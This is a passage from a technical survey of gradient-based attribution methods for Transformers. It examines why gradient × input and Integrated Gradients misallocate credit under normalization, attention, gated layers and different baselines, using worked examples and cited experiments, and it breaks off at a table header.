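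Scores can also rank inputs well when their total is badly wrong. On the same MNIST task, Ali and colleagues added patches to an empty graph, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of the correct digit's probability. Gradient × input reached 0.942 and the corrected scores 0.948, while a random order reached 0.324. The gap was wider on the film reviews, where gradient × input reached 0.847 and the corrected scores 0.908. Reading the gradient × input scores as shares of the output would be misleading on both tasks, but they are nearly as good as the corrected scores for finding which patches of a digit matter most.

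In recent language models, too, the attributions fail to add up to the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, used the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" to test two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He multiplied the input embeddings by the model's matrix of derivatives and compared the result with the output vector from which the model predicts the next word. The two did not match with ordinary derivatives. When he froze the normalization denominators, attention weights and activation gates, they matched with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Freezing all three is therefore enough to account for the whole output of a current model, at least for the input where the derivatives are computed, but this test, like the plots, does not isolate the effect of normalization.

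### Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline

IG should be immune, since completeness holds for the exact integral. The difficulty is in computing it. Consider an idealized case in which normalization is the first thing that happens to the input, no residual connection goes around it, and the baseline is zero. At a fraction α of the way along the path, the input is αx, its deviations from the mean are α(xᵢ − μ), and its variance is α² · Var. The normalized value is therefore

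yᵢ(α) = α(xᵢ − μ) / √(α² · Var + ε)

If ε were exactly zero, α would cancel, and the output would jump to its final value as soon as the path left the baseline. A small ε turns the jump into a very steep climb. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the value at α = 0.01 is

0.01 / √(0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.95

of its final size. About 95 percent of the change thus happens in the first 1 percent of the path. The first point of a 50-step sum lies at α = 0.02, where the normalized value has almost reached 99 percent of its final size, and the remaining points lie on a nearly flat stretch.

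If the output is one of these normalized values, the 50-step sum recovers about 3 percent of the change, and a 1,000-step sum recovers about 84 percent. Mehri and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of steps, the sum of the computed scores approaches zero as ε approaches zero. Almost the entire path is saturated here, even though IG was meant to overcome saturation. The usual check would still reveal the problem, because the scores would add up to far less than the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

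Several common set-ups avoid or reduce this effect. A baseline other than zero, such as the embedding of a mask token, usually changes the vector's direction along the path as well as its length, so the normalized value moves gradually. The same happens if the model adds position vectors before the first normalization and the path leaves them fixed. Small embeddings also make the change more gradual. With a variance of 0.0004, only about half of the change falls in the first tenth of the path, and a 50-step approximation misses about 6 percent of it. In a Pre-LN model, the signal through the residual connection still grows evenly with α. The output of the first block's branch still changes mostly near the baseline, but later blocks receive a vector whose direction changes along the path.

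Measurements on seven vision Transformers suggest that the numerical problem is serious even with residual connections. Mehri and colleagues computed IG with 50 steps from a zero baseline and compared the sum of the scores with the total that completeness requires. IG's average error was 6.2, compared with 8.3 for gradient × input, although the exact integral would have no error. On one of the models, a large CLIP network, the error was 8.2 for IG and 1.3 for gradient × input. Mehri and colleagues attribute IG's error to numerical instability and cite their proof about LayerNorm. Other nonlinear layers could also make 50 steps too few, so these measurements do not show how much normalization contributes.

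### Language models without LayerNorm

If normalization distorts gradient-based estimates, removing it should improve them. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the layer linear. Converting every layer at once breaks the model, so they converted one at a time and trained the model on ordinary web text between conversions, for 300 to 800 steps in total.

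The procedure worked on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered test set, the converted models' prediction loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's. They were also overconfident, and the largest failed badly on a few unusual texts. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues) lists as an open question whether the method extends to models beyond GPT-2 XL and the similar Pythia family.

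Direct logit attribution became exact. This method scores an internal component, such as an attention head, by its direct contribution to the output logits. It divides what the head adds to the residual stream by the final LayerNorm's standard deviation, held fixed at its value from the original run, and multiplies the result by the output matrix. Baroni and colleagues compared these scores with the effect of subtracting the head's contribution from the final vector and normalizing again. They did this for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

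| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error of direct logit attribution, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Same extra training, LayerNorm kept | 58% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, because the two calculations are identical once the last normalization is linear. The 49 percent is more informative because it measures how far the result with a frozen denominator can be from the effect of actually removing a component. Suppose the final vector is (5, 3, 1) and one head contributed (1, 0, −1) to it. Removing the head leaves (4, 3, 2), whose first normalized value is still 1.22, so the head has no direct effect on that value. The ordinary gradient correctly gives zero, but the frozen calculation gives 1/1.63 = 0.61. If the head had instead contributed (2, 0, −2), removing it would leave (3, 3, 3), and the first normalized value would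 drop from 1.22 to 0. The frozen calculation would then give the correct 1.22, while the ordinary gradient would still give zero. Freezing therefore guarantees the total of the scores, but an individual score may not match the effect of removing its component.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses a gradient to estimate how the output would change if an internal activation took the value it has on a different prompt. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused the method's errors, because its derivative is zero when the change points along the activation itself. Baroni and colleagues tested the estimates on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They looked at the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to do badly. Averaged across layers, accuracy was 0.026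 lower without LayerNorm than in a model that kept it and had the same extra training. The standard deviation between layers was 0.082, so the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

The blog post *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, which shares its title with the paper, concludes that other nonlinear parts, such as the softmax and the feed-forward layers, must be the main limit on attribution patching. That is reasonable for this model and task, but it does not carry over directly to gradient × input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the activation itself, which is the direction in which normalization cancels the score. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between two activations, which can point in a different direction. Baroni and colleagues did not compute gradient × input or IG scores for the input tokens of their converted models, although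 that comparison would show more directly how much normalization harms token attributions.

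## Attention and gated layers: double counting and vanishing gradients

Attention and gated feed-forward layers make gradient-based attributions too large in some cases and too small in others. When a layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, gradient × input assigns the whole product to each of them and so counts it twice. When a softmax gives nearly all its weight to one token, or to several tokens with the same content, the gradient through the attention scores almost vanishes, so whatever determined those scores gets almost no credit.

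### Full credit to both factors

The function f(a, b) = a · b outputs 6 at (2, 3). Its derivative is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so gradient × input gives 2 × 3 = 6 to a and 3 × 2 = 6 to b. These scores add up to 12, twice the output. Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline multiplies each input by its average derivative along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The derivative with respect to a rises steadily from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, while the derivative with respect to b averages 1. Each input therefore gets a score of 3, and the total equals the output of 6.

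The scaling argument used for ReLU networks and for normalization also explains the doubling. If multiplying the input by k multiplies both factors by k, it multiplies their product by k². Differentiating k² · f(x) at k = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 2f(x)

Mehri and colleagues prove the same result for the product of any two FullGrad-complete functions, with the bias terms included in the sum. For a product of n such functions, the sum is n times the output.

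Whether this double counting is an error depends on how one reads the scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Setting any one factor to zero reduces the output to zero, so leave-one-out assigns 24 to each factor, as does gradient × input. Each score is correct as the effect of removing that factor alone, but it is a mistake to read the scores as shares of a total.

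The doubled score is wrong under both readings when a single input feeds both factors. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input X = 3 that produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15. Their product is 180, and removing X lowers it by 180, but gradient × input assigns 360 to X.

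In a gated feed-forward layer, both factors always come from the same vector. The common SwiGLU design computes

SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x, where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. If the first branch used ReLU, the scores would add up to exactly twice the output (ignoring biases). SiLU adds a further error, because it is itself a product of z and a gate that depends on z:

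z · SiLU′(z) = SiLU(z) + z² · σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The last term is the excess. If a SwiGLU unit's gate branch is 1 before activation and its other branch is 2, the output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.46, but the gradient × input attributions sum to 3.32, about 2.3 times the output.

GELU works in nearly the same way, with the cumulative normal distribution as its gate. Neither function adds much error by itself. The excess is at most about 0.44 for SiLU and 0.29 for GELU, and it shrinks toward zero for large positive or negative inputs, where the gate is almost constant. The excess matters most for moderately negative inputs, where it can reverse the sign of the attribution. At z = −2, for example, SiLU outputs −0.24 but gradient × input gives +0.18.

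An experiment on EVA2-S, a small vision Transformer, supports this ranking of the errors. Mehri and colleagues corrected every kind of layer and then undid the corrections one at a time. The deletion score, where higher is better, was 71.7 with all corrections, 71.6 without the one for smooth activations, 67.0 without the one for SwiGLU's product, and 65.2 without the one for attention. They suggest that correcting the activations matters so little because the activations often operate where the gate is nearly constant.

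Double counting also interacts with normalization. In a Pre-LN model, the normalization at the start of each block cancels almost all of the total attribution that reaches it, doubled or not, so doubling affects how credit divides among tokens but barely changes the sum. Freezing the normalization denominator preserves the doubled total, and a route through three gated layers would then carry about eight times its proper score. This may be why Edin and colleagues found that halving the gradient at each product helped much more when they also froze the normalization.

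### The conservation equation for an attention head

An attention head multiplies queries by keys, and attention weights by values. If the weights were independent inputs, gradient × input would assign all of the head's output to the weights and all of it again to the values. But the weights have to sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, and only part of the credit assigned to the weights reaches the tokens.

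Ali and colleagues worked out how much does. Let xⱼ be the tokens that a head reads from, hᵢ the tokens that do the attending, and yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ the output for token i. (They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer.) With R for the gradient × input score, their conservation equation is

Σⱼ R(xⱼ) + Σᵢ R(hᵢ) = Σᵢ R(yᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ Covᵢ(s, x) · ∂f/∂yᵢ

The left side is the total that the head passes down, and the first term on the right is the total that it receives. The second term is the error. It contains the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, with each token counted according to its attention weight:

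Covᵢ(s, x) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̄ᵢ)

where s̄ᵢ and x̄ᵢ are the averages under the same weights.

A quick way to derive this is to scale every token vector by a factor k. This multiplies the attention scores by k², because each score is the product of a query and a key. At k = 1, the attention weight aᵢⱼ changes at the rate 2aᵢⱼ(sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ), which shifts attention toward tokens with above-average scores. Multiplying these changes by the token vectors and summing gives twice the covariance between the scores and the token vectors, with half coming through the query and half through the key.

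Ali and colleagues state the equation assuming that the scores and the token vectors both average to zero under the attention weights. The general version in their appendix replaces the doubled covariance with two terms, one with only the scores centered and one with only the vectors centered. Each term equals the covariance, since centering one of the two variables is enough. The equation therefore holds without the assumption, as long as the queries and keys have no biases.

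The error can be large. Suppose a head reads from two tokens with contents 4 and 0 and attention scores 1.1 and 0. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3. The covariance is 0.82, so the gradient × input scores add up to 3 + 2 × 0.82 ≈ 4.65. If the contents are instead 0 and 4 and the attention scores are 0 and −1.1, the weights are the same and the output is 1, but the covariance is −0.82 and the gradient × input scores add up to −0.65. This sum has the wrong sign because the head gives more weight to the token with the smaller content.

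Attention can therefore inflate, shrink or reverse the total rather than simply double it, depending on which tokens get the most weight. In the models that Ali and colleagues trained, this seems to have harmed the ranking of inputs only modestly. They tested rankings by adding the top-scored inputs first and measuring the area under the curve. Freezing the attention weights alone raised that area on six of nine datasets, by at most 0.025, and lowered it slightly on two.

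The covariance is zero when all the scores or all the token vectors are equal. It is also close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight, since there is then almost no variation. A head in this state passes on the correct total, but its gradient contains almost no information about why that token got the weight.

### When the softmax saturates

If an attention head has scores of 10 and 0 for two tokens, the first token's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), or about 0.00005 here. If the first token's value is 1 and the second's is 0, the head outputs almost exactly 1. Gradient × input then attributes about 10 × 0.00005 = 0.0005 of the output to the first score. Setting that score to zero would split the attention evenly and lower the output by about 0.5, so the attribution is about a thousand times too small.

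The derivative a(1 − a) is also tiny when the weight is close to 0. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes both cases and, to improve training, multiplies the attention weight by the attention score so that more gradient gets through. If the aim of attribution is to estimate the effect of removing a token, an attribution score near zero is right for a token with a weight near 0, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output, but badly wrong for a token with a weight near 1.

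When the softmax saturates, the gradient still reaches the attended token through its value, because the derivative of the output with respect to that value is the attention weight, 0.99995. But almost no credit goes to the inputs for their role in choosing that token. Suppose that in the film review, a head at "superb" copies information from "acting" and ignores "plot". If its softmax is saturated, "acting" gets credit for the information copied, but "superb" gets almost none for supplying the query that selected "acting".

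Gradients can also mislead when attention is evenly split. You et al. point out that if the scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal even though individual inputs may strongly influence the output. With scores of 10 and 10 and the same values as before, the output is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to the first score is 0.25. Gradient × input therefore gives 2.5, five times the output, whereas setting the score to zero would lower the output by only 0.5. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so its slope is the same at (10, 10) as at (0, 0), but gradient × input multiplies that slope by 10.

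Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the complete gradient for a text classifier with a single attention head. A special classification token supplies the query q, and a vector of output weights w turns the head's output into the classifier's score. For token t, with key and value matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ, the gradient is

∂f/∂xₜ = aₜ · Wᵥᵀw + (aₜ/√dₖ) · [w · (vₜ − v̄)] · Wₖᵀq

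where v̄ = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ is the attention-weighted average of the values. The first term is the route through the token's value and the second is the route through its key. The second term vanishes when the token's value equals the average, or differs from it only in ways that w ignores. Saturation produces this result because a token with nearly all the weight is nearly the whole average. It also happens when attention is spread over several tokens that have the same value.

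### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues call this second case attention self-repair. If two tokens carry the same information and a head attends to both, lowering one token's attention score moves weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same.

They derive the gradient from the two derivatives of the softmax. Raising score sⱼ raises its own weight at the rate aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) and lowers every other weight aₖ at the rate aₖaⱼ. If gₖ is the derivative of the model's output with respect to weight aₖ, the chain rule gives

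∂f/∂sⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Every term compares two tokens, so tokens that affect the output equally cancel each other out.

Their example has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). If the model's output is simply the head's output, each gₖ equals the corresponding value. The formula then gives the first score a gradient of 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The second score's gradient is zero because of the same cancellation, and the third's is zero because its weight is zero. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, since the other then receives all the attention. Removing both moves the attention to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

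A real softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues also prove a bound. Suppose that all the tokens with weights above some small ε have the same gₖ. Then for each of these tokens

|∂f/∂sⱼ| ≤ ε · aⱼ · Σₖ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum runs over the remaining tokens, whose weights are at most ε. The smaller those weights are, the closer the gradient is to zero. The values themselves don't have to be identical, as long as they have the same effect on the output.

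As with saturation, gradients still pass through the values. Each of the two tokens in the example still gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 through its value, and these scores add up to the output. Self-repair therefore mainly hides the contribution of whatever produced the queries and keys, such as attention heads in earlier layers. Input words lose credit only to the extent that they affected the output through those queries and keys.

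To check whether self-repair happens in trained language models, Edin and colleagues compared the effect of ablating attention scores jointly with the effects of ablating each one separately. They found sets of scores with strong self-repair in Llama-3.2 1B and reported similar results for Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B. For the scores with strong self-repair, the ordinary gradient gave lower attributions than a gradient computed with a flatter softmax in the backward pass.

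These results are good evidence that self-repair occurs in several model families, but weaker evidence that it is a main cause of unfaithful attributions. The flatter softmax made attributions more faithful on most models, though it sometimes made them less faithful on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. It also changes the backward pass in ways other than reducing self-repair, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish that the reduction caused the improvement.

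### Does a redundant token deserve credit?

The zero gradient in the self-repair example correctly describes the effect of a small change to one score, and LOO also gives zero for either token. Calling the zero gradient a fault assumes that a token can deserve credit even if removing it has no effect.

Edin and colleagues defend that assumption with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Stopping one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither was responsible. Only stopping both shows that they were. By the same reasoning, if a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and either is enough for a high score, both words should get credit.

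They limit the principle to components that were contributing before any intervention. Their example is Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who was assassinated in 1914. Had he survived, he might later have died of cancer, but nobody would list cancer as a cause of his actual death. Similarly, a backup attention head that becomes active only after another head is removed should get no credit for the original output.

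In LOO's favor, it measures the actual change in the model's output when a feature is removed. You et al. use it as their reference for each feature's true contribution. To someone asking whether deleting "superb" would change the prediction, zero is the right answer and 0.5 would be misleading. LOO also satisfies implementation invariance, because it depends only on the function the model computes.

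The firing-squad principle cannot satisfy that requirement in general. Two networks might both give a high score whenever a review contains "superb" or "wonderful", but the first always reads both words, while the second reads "wonderful" only if "superb" is missing. They give the same output for every review. Yet when both words are present, under the principle, both words get credit in the first network and only "superb" gets credit in the second. Supporters can reply that this is a real difference in how the networks work, and that an explanation of a mechanism should include it. But the attribution then depends on details that no test of inputs and outputs can detect.

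LOO gives "superb" and "wonderful" zero attribution each, which leaves the high score unexplained, and it gives each factor of a product the full output. Gradient × input does the same in both cases, so double counting and self-repair arise partly from using a one-at-a-time measure to divide a total among inputs.

Even deletion-based methods treat redundant words differently. LIME deletes many words at once, so some of its altered texts lack both redundant words. For their one-head classifier, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score in a long text is approximately proportional to its attention weight times its value, minus the same product for the placeholder that replaces deleted words. Redundant words still receive credit because a word's score can be nonzero even when its value equals the average of the others.

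Each side also evaluates methods with tests that suit its own standard. Edin et al. use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove or keep groups of tokens and so favor methods that give high scores to both redundant words. You et al. measure agreement with LOO, which favors methods that give both words zero. Better results on either test therefore don't show which standard is right. LOO is better for predicting the effect of a single edit, while joint removal is better for finding everything that supports an output.

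### What Integrated Gradients fixes

The table compares three calculations on the examples above. In the two softmax examples, the values stay fixed and only the attention scores vary. Zero is both the baseline score and the score that represents removal. The redundant case uses scores of 10, 10 and 0, which produce weights very close to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Example | Effect of setting one input to zero | Gradient × input | IG from zero |
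|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 2 and 3 | 6 for each | 6 for each | 3 for each |
| Query × key from one input | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Saturated softmax, first score | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Two redundant scores | 0.00002 for each | 0.0001 for each | 0.17 for each |

IG scores must add up to the change in output, which removes double counting, the excess from GELU and SiLU, and the covariance error in attention. Products are also easy to integrate numerically. With 50 steps, IG gives each factor of 2 × 3 a score of 3.06, close to the exact value of 3. A nonzero baseline can still make the split between factors uneven.

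IG also handles the saturated softmax, because its path starts where the two scores are equal and the slope is large. A 50-step sum gives 0.475, close to the exact 0.5.

IG assigns credit to both redundant scores because its path lowers them together. Their combined attribution of 0.33 equals the drop in output when both are set to zero. In this example, IG's result is therefore consistent with the firing-squad argument and not with LOO. But because IG satisfies implementation invariance, it cannot distinguish a word the model used from a backup that would have replaced it, so it does not resolve the dispute about redundancy. A user who wants the effect of deleting one word will also still get the wrong number from IG.

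These results depend on the attention scores growing gradually along the path. In the first block of a Pre-LN model, normalization can cause a jump near a zero baseline, which makes the attention scores jump too. When this happens, most of the change in the softmax occurs before the first of the 50 steps, so the computed IG omits it.

IG's advantage over gradient × input varies greatly between models. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, Edin and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.51 for IG and 0.09 for gradient × input on Gemma-2 2B. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, IG scored 0.00 and gradient × input scored 0.27. They did not trace the cause of this reversal, which could be the baseline, the number of steps or Qwen's unusually large gradients.

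## Integrated Gradients on text: the baseline and the path

Integrated Gradients (IG) is complete in any Transformer. The proof requires only that the output vary smoothly along the path from the baseline to the input, which it does even with softmax attention, gated layers and normalization (as long as ε is positive). But completeness fixes only the total of the scores, not how IG splits it among the words. If a classifier gives the film review a logit of 3 and the baseline a logit of 0, the scores are complete when "superb" gets 3 and every other word gets 0, but also when "The" gets 3 and the rest get 0.

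How IG splits the total attribution among the inputs depends on the path's starting point and route. For images, it is natural to start from a black image and gradually fade in the input. Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image, and a straight line between two embeddings passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

### Why a correct total is not enough

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods like IG can be no better than guessing at revealing how a model responds to a small change in one feature. Their result covers every method that is complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

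Three models with a single input x show how this happens:

f(x) = x

g(x) = min(2x, 3 − 2x)

h(x) = |x − ½| + ½

With only one feature, completeness means that IG returns the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, f and g both get a score of 1, even though raising x slightly increases f and lowers g. The function h gets a score of 0 because h(0) is already 1, even though h is identical to f for every x above ½.

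The general theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behavior near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, because one can change the model's output at the baseline without touching its behavior near the input. This requires two conditions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain any local behavior in question, continued outside the neighborhood by two linear pieces.

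ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and IG does reveal their slope. A Transformer with smooth activations can approximate such functions closely but not exactly.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst possible model. Any decision rule that sees only the scores then satisfies

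specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, so no such rule can beat it. The plain gradient can reach 1 on both if the change is small enough.

Because the worst possible model may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance on very simple models, such as *ax*² − *x* with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, with a baseline distribution that has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the attribution is *a*/4 − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in 31 percent of draws.

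They also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular or image datasets. On 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. IG and SHAP did about as well as guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On simple tables, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

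*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a limit on explaining complex models with many linear pieces, and presents a result it considers bleaker, a failure on simple functions with one group of correlated features. This description undersells the theorem, which requires a rich class of models, but its individual counterexamples can be as simple as g and h. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking correlated features, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a ranking faithful to one model can be unfaithful to another. This limit concerns stability between models, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even when there is only one model to explain.

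None of the experiments used text. People who look at highlighted words usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed, which is a large change to the input. If removing a word means replacing it with the baseline, the theorem does not apply because its first condition fails. The exact IG score is then correct for a one-word text, but it may not be for longer texts, because IG moves all the words to the baseline together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is often practical for a single sentence.

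### Choosing the baseline

Bau Lab lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens and averages as baselines for language models. An ordinary token with little meaning, such as a space, is another option. None of these is guaranteed to be neutral.

The zero vector is a popular baseline because it is available in every model. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used it with 50 steps on two Phi-3 language models to find which words in a prompt lead them to classify it as an evaluation rather than real use. But the zero vector usually corresponds to no token, and a normalization layer can cause most of the change in output to occur at the very start of the path from it.

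Padding tokens fill up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Mask tokens hide words that models such as BERT learn to predict during training. Two papers prefer the mask to padding as the baseline, but they give conflicting explanations, and neither tests its own. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word, while training should leave the mask embedding about equally close to every word. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) suggest instead that training may have changed the padding embedding.

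Sinha Roy and Kundu do offer a direct check. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output for texts made up entirely of mask or padding tokens:

| Baseline text | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
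| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In texts of 25 tokens or more, the mask baseline is close to neutral and the padding baseline is not. In very short texts, the mask is hardly better than padding. An output near zero is only a partial test of a baseline, because the path can still start in a region where the model's gradients mean little.

Most models that generate text have no mask token. Enguehard suggests padding as the baseline for GPT-2, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector for GPT models in general, but neither paper tests this advice. GPT-2 also comes without a padding token. Users commonly substitute its end-of-text token, which the model has learned to treat as a boundary between documents.

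### Keeping the path near real words

Halfway along the straight line from "superb" to the baseline is a vector that the model never met in training. Its gradient there may say little about how the model handles words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measure the problem with the word-approximation error, the average distance from the m points on the path to the nearest word in the vocabulary V:

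WAE = (1/m) Σₖ minᵥ dist(wᵏ, v), for v in V

Discretized IG (DIG) makes the path pass closer to the embeddings of real words. It builds the path from the input word back to the baseline by repeating two steps.

DIG first runs an anchor search, which picks one of the current word's nearest neighbors in the vocabulary as the anchor. It then applies a monotone correction so that every coordinate moves steadily from the word's value to the baseline's. Anchor coordinates that already lie between the two stay as they are, and DIG replaces each of the others with a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline. The corrected anchor becomes a point on the path, and the next search starts from the uncorrected anchor.

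For example, take a word at (4, 2), a baseline at (0, 0), an anchor at (3, 5) and m = 4. The anchor's first coordinate lies between 0 and 4, so it stays at 3. The second lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so it becomes 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The path therefore passes through (3, 1.5), which no longer corresponds to a real word.

Sanyal and Ren tried two ways of picking the anchor. The greedy version picks the neighbor that the correction will move least, and the other, MaxCount, picks the neighbor with the most coordinates already in range. With the points in place, DIG multiplies each gradient by the distance to the next point and adds up the results:

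DIGᵢ(x) ≈ Σₖ ∂f(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

"Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models" compares its method, DIG, with IG on three BERT-style models and three sets of English film reviews, using padding as the baseline and removing the top 20 percent of words. It reports that DIG did better in eight of the nine combinations. On the SST-2 dataset with DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), greedy DIG had a comprehensiveness of 0.310, against 0.248 for IG. The word-approximation error fell from 0.344 with IG to 0.229 with greedy DIG, so the points on the path were closer to real words but still some way off.

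It is doubtful that closeness to words caused the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also scored each method by log-odds, the average change in the log-probability of the prediction after padding replaces the words with the highest attributions. Lower is better. The correlation between log-odds and word-approximation error averaged only 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00. When they picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, log-odds on IMDB reviews with DistilBERT improved from −0.446 for IG to −0.834, while the best version of DIG reached −0.878. Random anchors gave about 90 percent of the gain on IMDB and about two thirds on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren take this as evidence that being near any real word helps. It also fits the simpler explanation that almost any indirect path works better than a straight line to the padding token.

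The monotone correction may also be unnecessary. Sanyal and Ren introduced it because they thought the sum in the formula requires a monotone path. Enguehard points out that a more general kind of integral allows paths that double back and still satisfies completeness. DIG could then use the anchors themselves, with a word-approximation error of zero. However, a path that doubles back can give a feature a negative score even when raising that feature never lowers the output along the path. One example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first raises x₁ to 2, then raises x₂ to 1, and finally lowers x₁ back to 1. The scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which add up to 1 as completeness requires.

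Sinha Roy and Kundu raise a different objection, that DIG's chain of neighbors can move far from both the word and the baseline and be unevenly spaced. Their Uniform Discretized IG (UDIG) first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for an anchor near each one and applies the same correction. This keeps the path close to the line but requires an extra search at every point.

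### Moving one word at a time

Bending each word's path does not address what happens to the sentence. IG and DIG move every word at once, so halfway along the straight path "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" becomes a string of nine vectors, each half word and half baseline. Enguehard argues that such mixtures can be meaningless or have a different meaning from the original. His Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) moves a single word and leaves the rest of the text intact. If x̄ⁱ is the original text with a mask token in place of word i, the score for coordinate j of that word is

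SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

Adding up the coordinates gives the word's score, and SIG then divides all the scores by their common norm. Each word now has its own baseline text, so completeness holds for each word separately:

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = f(x) − f(x̄ⁱ)

The word scores no longer sum to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a fully masked text. On SST-2 with BERT, the gap was 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG with the same 50 steps.

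The right-hand side of the equation is the change in output when a mask token replaces word i. This is leave-one-out (LOO) with a mask instead of a deletion, and it can be computed without gradients, which Enguehard does not mention. For a sentence of 25 words, SIG with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradient computations, while masking each word in turn needs 26 ordinary runs of the model and produces the same ranking without integration error. This matters in practice because SIG took about five days to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT on one graphics card. Enguehard compared SIG with five other attribution methods but not with plain masking.

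SIG therefore also shares LOO's blind spot for redundant words, which IG from a fully masked baseline can avoid.

### How the baseline reversed the ranking

Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's comparison with both baselines. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST-2 with DistilBERT, where higher is better.

| Method | Padding baseline, original test (2021) | Padding baseline, repeat (2023) | Mask baseline (2023) |
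|---|---|---|---|
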